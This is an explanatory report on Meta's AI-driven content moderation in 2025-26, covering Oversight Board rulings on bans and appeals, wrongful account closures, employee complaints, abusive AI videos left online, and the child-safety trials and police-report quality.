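The Board also found Meta's penalties confusing and badly graduated. One of Meta's pages listed a 30-day restriction on posting after five strikes, while another said ten. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules. The only penalty short of a ban is losing access to live broadcasting, which only users with more than 1,000 followers have. Meta had restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but its owner kept posting abuse. The Board suggested temporarily stopping such users from posting.

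More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms, mostly from people who did not understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said they had been falsely accused of child sexual exploitation. Others said Meta refused their appeals within moments. The Board responded that an appeal is not effective if a company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" and expects a different result. It wanted users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. It wrote that this mattered most for "one and done" bans, because someone can lose an account through a single automated error.

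The case was a poor test of those complaints. Meta chose it, and the company's specialists had closed the account after two internal reviews. The Board did not hear from the account's owner and never had to decide whether software had banned an innocent person. It would have learned much more about Meta's automated bans and appeals from a case like Hanson's.

Because this was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta, which it expects to make in later account cases. Among other things, it asked platforms to tell users what part automation played in a ban, to keep the reasons available after closing an account, and to publish the number of bans under each system by region and language. Meta considers its EU reports enough to meet an earlier request for regional figures.

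Meta had promised to implement the Board's decision, but the Board upheld the ban, so there was nothing to reverse. Meta does not appear to have published a response to the principles. Before the ruling, Turner (2026) wrote for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the review would bring greater transparency to decisions about accounts. Meta also says it has committed to implementing 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations or "exploring the feasibility" of doing so, so the figure does not show how many it will implement.

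### The Board on automated enforcement

The Oversight Board had warned about automation before Meta's March announcement. It wrote in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that machines already made most moderation decisions and that automation "amplifies human error", because biases in training data and system design carry over into decisions made too quickly for much human oversight.

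Responding to the announcement, Aswad and colleagues worried that LLMs would in effect decide which speech stays online without putting human rights at the core. They called for independent oversight and regular audits of how the models actually perform, with people using the results to retrain them. Meta had said it would work with the Board and other outsiders during the transition, and it has since given the Board confidential access to the new system.

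The study the Oversight Board announced in October will cover when a system should pass a case to a person and how appeals should work. Meta has described these parts of its process least. The Board can recommend changes, but Meta does not have to accept them.

In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell was more positive about Meta's support assistant as a way to make appeals easier to follow. In its ruling, the Board added the condition that the assistant's answers must match the rules. That will be difficult while Meta's own pages give different numbers of strikes.

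### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people have lost accounts by mistake. Complaints continued through 2026 after the wave of bans in mid-2025, and by July more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The number of signatures doesn't measure mistaken bans, because some signers may have broken the rules or signed in sympathy, and many victims will never have heard of the petition.

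The number of accounts Meta closes, which McConnell puts at billions a year, gives a better idea of the possible scale. If Meta closed two billion accounts and one in 1,000 belonged to a real user who had done nothing wrong, two million people would be affected. Meta does not appear to have published an estimate of the actual share.

Some of the causes are known:

Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Several people who wrote to the Board described the same thing.

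Meta blamed its automated protections for suspending No Kings in October 2026. The bug that briefly raised Meta's false positives in late 2025 may also have closed accounts.

**Bans after one violation.** Suppose software wrongly flags one harmless photo in 100,000 as child abuse. If one flag is enough for a ban, someone who uploads 1,000 photos has about a 1% chance of losing the account. If a ban took five flags, and the mistakes were independent, the chance would be close to zero. This may be why so many wrongly banned users say they were accused of child abuse. Meta cannot wait for a fifth abuse image, but it could lock the account at once and have a person look at the photo before making the ban permanent.

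A ban on one account can lead to the loss of others. Some banned users opened new accounts to buy Meta Verified and ask for help with their old ones. Meta then closed the new accounts because banned users may not create others. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom Meta banned three times, also lost access to WhatsApp, which many Europeans use for work and childcare.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts that *The New York Times* asked about. If so, those bans can't be blamed on LLMs or used as evidence that the new models are worse, and better models might have prevented some of them. But his answer covers only the original decisions, not why the appeals failed.

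*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that critics also accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts. Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. These reports deserve investigation, but they cannot establish political bias by themselves, because a group that monitors censorship is likely to hear from people who already suspect it. Establishing bias would also require knowing how often Meta wrongly bans comparable accounts with other views.

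Many people known to have recovered their accounts had outside help. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened. Emília Bizzotto, the Brazilian journalist, needed a court battle and inquiries from a magazine. Others have sued in small claims court. Recovery did not always last. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then restored it a second time.

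Successful ordinary appeals rarely make the news, but these cases show that Meta sometimes reverses a decision it has called final after a journalist or a judge takes an interest. The original appeal should have caught those mistakes, and most users can't get a journalist to take up their case.

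## Complaints from staff, users and child-safety investigators

Some Meta employees said in 2026 that the company's AI removed too many legitimate posts. Journalists and campaigners also found that abusive AI-generated videos stayed on Facebook after users had reported them. Meanwhile, American states took Meta to court over child safety, and a New Mexico jury heard that many police units had stopped accepting Meta's reports of child exploitation.

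### What employees told *The Guardian*

Aisha Down's investigation for *The Guardian*, published on 25 November 2026, relied on several unnamed employees. According to the passage Heer quotes, one described "skeleton teams" of moderators, some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré reversed the figures, writing that some teams still had half or two-thirds of their staff.

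According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), one employee said Meta was removing both low-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time staff who handled the more complex cases. The loss of the full-time staff is harder to reconcile with Meta's plan, because the company had promised in March to leave the most complex decisions to people. The same employee said that several times recently they had gone to raise an issue with a moderation team and found the whole team gone.

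The employees said the AI often removed posts it should have left up, and had particular trouble with nuance. They also said that mistakes had become harder to correct, and that even users who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help, especially with complicated cases. Many of the people known to have recovered wrongly banned accounts had outside help, so users would be losing one of the few routes that had worked.

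Employees are likely to know whether a team still exists, but less likely to know how often the AI is wrong, because a person who sees 20 wrongful removals cannot tell whether they are out of a thousand or a million. They also had other reasons to be angry with Meta. Besides the layoffs, there was a staff revolt over the company's tracking of employees' keystrokes to train AI, according to The Next Web (2026). But their account agrees with what employees told the *Financial Times* in June, although some of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

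Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It repeated that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes and found 10% more violations than people did, and added that users could appeal. The statement did not mention the size of the moderation teams.

### Takedowns at political moments

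*The Guardian* linked these complaints to sudden restrictions on political accounts. It described the suspension of No Kings before the American midterm elections as an isolated case, and other incidents as "mass takedowns" that affected dozens of accounts over several days. Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, documented 210 takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. It tracked takedowns in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States.

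The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 18 to 110. But almost half of the 2026 period came before Meta announced its new systems on 19 March. Monthly counts would help to show whether the increase began before or after the systems arrived. The total may also have grown because more people had heard of Repro Uncensored and reported their cases to it.

The group said Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts that supported President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during Brazil's election runoff. Meta answered that courts or Brazil's election rules had required most of these takedowns. If so, more accurate AI would not have prevented those, because Meta had to comply whether or not a post broke its own rules. Meta's answer does not explain the remaining takedowns.

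The employees thought AI had played a part in such incidents, and said they could not rule out political considerations in the design of the systems. They said AI had helped Meta obscure controversial decisions, such as changes in late 2023 that drastically limited posts from people in Palestine. One said AI offered "plausible deniability", a phrase Sarah Roberts had used about outsourced moderation. According to *The Guardian*, the systems combine LLMs with older algorithms and are opaque even to Meta's staff. An employee may therefore be unable to find out which part limited a post, or why.

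The Palestinian example predates the systems Meta announced in March by more than two years, so it is evidence about Meta's earlier automation. The Oversight Board has warned that AI can "lean to one side of ideological divides", which can happen without anyone at Meta intending it. So Meta could be sincere when it denies enforcing its rules by political affiliation, and the employees could still be right that some groups lose more posts.

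On the conflict, Meta said it had carried out independent human rights due diligence and had worked since 2022 on the resulting recommendations. One measure was a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. This is a sensible use of software, but it works only while Meta employs enough moderators who know each dialect.

### Abusive AI videos that stayed up

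In September 2026, *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) reported that a large number of Facebook accounts had uploaded AI-generated videos of violence against babies and young children, and that Meta was barely taking them down. Two months later, *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described accounts that posted nearly photorealistic videos of older male coaches sexually touching young female athletes, some of whom looked like teenagers.

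Users reported the coach videos, and Meta responded that they did not break its rules. It reversed that decision when Harrison Dupré followed up. Either software or a person could have made the original decision, so the case shows that Meta's reporting process failed but not that an LLM was to blame.

Some reports never reach a person. The Oversight Board (2026) examined a post about a war, with a video that several commenters recognised as AI-generated. The post drew more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but Meta did not review it. After the Board selected the case, Meta decided that the post broke no misinformation rule because it did not directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. When the Board then asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them for inauthenticity and engagement abuse, which removed both the page and the post. A reviewer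 or an AI model that applied the misinformation rule to the post alone would have left it up.

Another video, a realistic deepfake, showed a Scottish councillor making an inflammatory remark about refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video. The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked it to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (2026).

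The Integrity Institute, which works on social media safety, described a similar failure in its *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*. Several users had reported a sexualised AI imitation of a person who had not consented to it, but none of the reports reached human review. The institute also objected that Meta had no separate rule against fabricating someone's likeness without consent, and that its definition of "intimate" depended on visible nudity.

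The councillor's video dates from November 2025, before Meta announced its new systems. Failures like this are partly an argument for LLMs, which could examine every report within seconds, including those that human reviewers never reach. But faster review would not help if the model wrongly dismissed the same videos.

**Advertisements.** Although Meta reviews advertisements before they run, the Tech Transparency Project found 332 that contained child sexual abuse imagery, mostly AI-altered photographs of children. Meta had removed 183 of them by 1 September 2026. It received the findings the next day and removed the other 149 within hours, but dozens more ran over the following days.

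Meta had told *Wired* in August that many of the first 53 advertisements the project found were older than the company's new technology for blocking violations at upload. The project says hundreds more ran after that. This shows the new technology missed some advertisements, but nobody outside Meta knows how many it stopped. Meta says it removed over 344,000 related advertisements, for "nudify" apps that create fake nude images of people, between November 2025 and January 2026.

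The project also found that Meta had given the wrong reason for many of its removals. Of the 183 advertisements already taken down, 113 carried notices that did not mention children but cited rules on adult content or gave a generic reason. Meta corrected the notices after the project pointed out the errors. If Meta's statistics use the same labels, they understate child exploitation in advertising and overstate violations involving adults. The project asked Meta how it categorises such violations, but Meta did not answer.

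### How Meta can remove too much and too little

Making a moderation system stricter usually means it catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. One explanation for why Meta both misses violations and removes harmless posts is that the two mistakes happen to different kinds of content. For example, a model that learned to recognise sexual content mainly from pictures of naked people might give a museum's photo of a nude statue a score of 0.92 and an AI-generated video of a coach groping a clothed athlete a score of 0.30.

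| Threshold for removal | Photo of the statue | Abusive video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Left up | Left up |
| 0.90 | Wrongly removed | Left up |
| 0.25 | Wrongly removed | Removed |

No threshold gets both decisions right, because the model gives the harmless picture a higher score than the abusive one. Meta would have to improve the model, for example with a written rule about the behaviour in the video. An LLM should be better than a classifier at applying such a rule. Hash matching does not help much, because each new AI-generated video is a new file.

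Staff cuts can increase both wrongful removals and missed violations even if the software stays the same. If the software wrongly removes 100 posts a day and leaves up 100 violations that users report, a team that corrects 150 of these 200 mistakes leaves 50. If Meta halves the team and it corrects only 75, then 125 mistakes remain, including some of each kind. Meta's tests of its AI against reviewers would not detect the change, because they compare first decisions, not how many mistakes the company later corrects.

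### The child-safety trials

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, claimed that Facebook and Instagram enabled adults to obtain sexually explicit images from children and had become a marketplace for child abuse material. The trial opened on 9 February 2026 and was due to last six weeks. Meta announced its new AI near the trial's scheduled end.

Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that "harmful content does get past" its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). The lawyer argued that Meta had not deceived anyone because it had disclosed this.

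Brian Levine, who directs a university cybersecurity institute, took the jury through Meta's internal documents. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reported these points from his testimony:

- A 2018 report explained that Instagram had trouble detecting inappropriate contact with children because it did not know users' ages. Most sexualised conversations took place in private messages, which received little review.
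- Meta knew of about eight million accounts that had interacted inappropriately with children. Minors made up about 31% of those accounts' friends, whom they had found through Meta's recommendations.
- In 2023 a senior policy executive listed Meta's limits on contact between adults and children and then wrote that the company had never enforced them.

Better AI for reviewing posts would do little about most of this. When Meta encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, as it does on Facebook's Messenger, AI cannot examine them unless one of those two people reports them. It also cannot enforce a limit that Meta has chosen not to apply. Meta could stop recommending children's accounts to adults with a record of inappropriate contact without having to judge what those adults post.

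The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the harm its apps did to mental health, and set a penalty of $375 million. On 6 August a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million (Law360, *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*) for treatment and prevention programmes (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). The judge also ordered limits on teenagers' use and other safety changes for five years (The Irish Times, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing*, 2026).

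A second trial, against Meta and Google, started in Los Angeles on the same day as the New Mexico trial. By late March the jury had found Meta and Google's YouTube liable because the design of their products had fostered addiction in a young woman and harmed her mental health. Malinga (2026), in *New AI tools for Facebook, Instagram to ‘reduce friction’*, reported that industry commentators saw the AI announcement partly as an attempt to repair Meta's image. But the Los Angeles verdict was about design, and even perfect enforcement of the Community Standards would not make an app less addictive.

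In August, Meta settled with nearly all the other states to end a third trial, in Oakland. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Meta had also agreed to stronger child-safety measures. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The $12.19 billion averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

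New Mexico and Florida are not part of the settlement, which still needed court approval when the states announced it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Florida's attorney general called the payment "peanuts". The settlement does not directly affect thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

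### Reports that police could not use

The New Mexico jury also heard from Fallon McNulty, who heads the Exploited Children Division at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. She testified that she had written to Meta in 2023 to warn that the child exploitation reports it sends to the center lacked credibility with law enforcement. At the time, about two-thirds of America's Internet Crimes Against Children units, which investigate these offences, declined tips from Meta.

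McNulty described two persistent faults in Meta's reports: they repeatedly covered the same memes and viral content, and for hacked accounts they identified only the original owner, which led investigators to a dead end. Several users whose accounts were hacked also found that Meta held them responsible for the hackers' posts. If Meta made the same mistake in a report to the police, an innocent person could become a suspect.

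In the testimony that Hughes describes, McNulty did not blame AI for these faults. Automation may explain the repeated memes, because software that matches known files flags every copy regardless of why someone shared it. LLMs are an unlikely cause, since the complaints date from 2023 and some of the problems had already gone on for years.

Meta's platforms still sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last three months of 2025. Over two million concerned photos and videos of abuse, and at least another 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as attempts to solicit images or arrange a meeting. Meta has not published the share of reports that police could use.

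More reports can lead to fewer successful investigations. Suppose a police unit has time to examine 100 tips a week and receives 200, half of them useful. If it chooses at random, it finds about 50 real cases. New software then raises the weekly total to 1,000 tips, of which 150 are useful, 50 more than before. The unit can still examine only 100, so it now finds about 15 real cases.

An LLM could help if Meta used it to separate memes from new abuse, detect signs that an account had been hijacked and put the most urgent reports first. It could make the problem worse if Meta used it mainly to find more suspicious material. McNulty explained under cross-examination that American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but lets them choose much of what to include. The usefulness of a report therefore depends largely on the company.

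In court, Meta's lawyers emphasised its long relationship with the center, which it helps fund. Zuckerberg had told Congress in January 2024 that Meta found and reported more such material than anyone else in the industry. That claim does not address the police's complaint, which was about the quality of the reports. McNulty acknowledged that Meta's reports had improved over the previous two years or so, but also described a severe decline in their quality and quantity in 2024.

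### The case for AI moderation

In Meta's defence, many of these failures happened when people did much more of the work. Human review did not prevent the unusable police reports, and the journalist whom an Instagram user threatened with a bullseye got help only because she had contacts at Meta. An AI that checked such a post as soon as it appeared could act before many people saw it. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts said the company was committed to making fewer mistakes and protecting accounts, and that "AI is delivering on both".

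AI can also spare people from reviewing graphic material. Former moderators in Kenya, some paid as little as $1.50 an hour, described severe mental health problems after doing this work.

Some critics, including Heer, fault both the earlier moderation system and the AI one. APC said moderation had long depended on "underpaid workers" and "outsourced trauma", and criticised the earlier system for chronic understaffing, inconsistent decisions and slow or inadequate responses to appeals. It still opposed Meta's cuts to safety teams.

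Some of APC's evidence that such cuts are dangerous comes from X, which dismantled much of its safety operation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. CCDH found that use of derogatory terms later rose 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. But Musk also reinstated suspended accounts and sold verification, so the staff cuts cannot explain the whole increase. X is also an imperfect guide to what will happen on Facebook and Instagram because Meta has kept its ban on slurs and is replacing some of its reviewers with newer AI.
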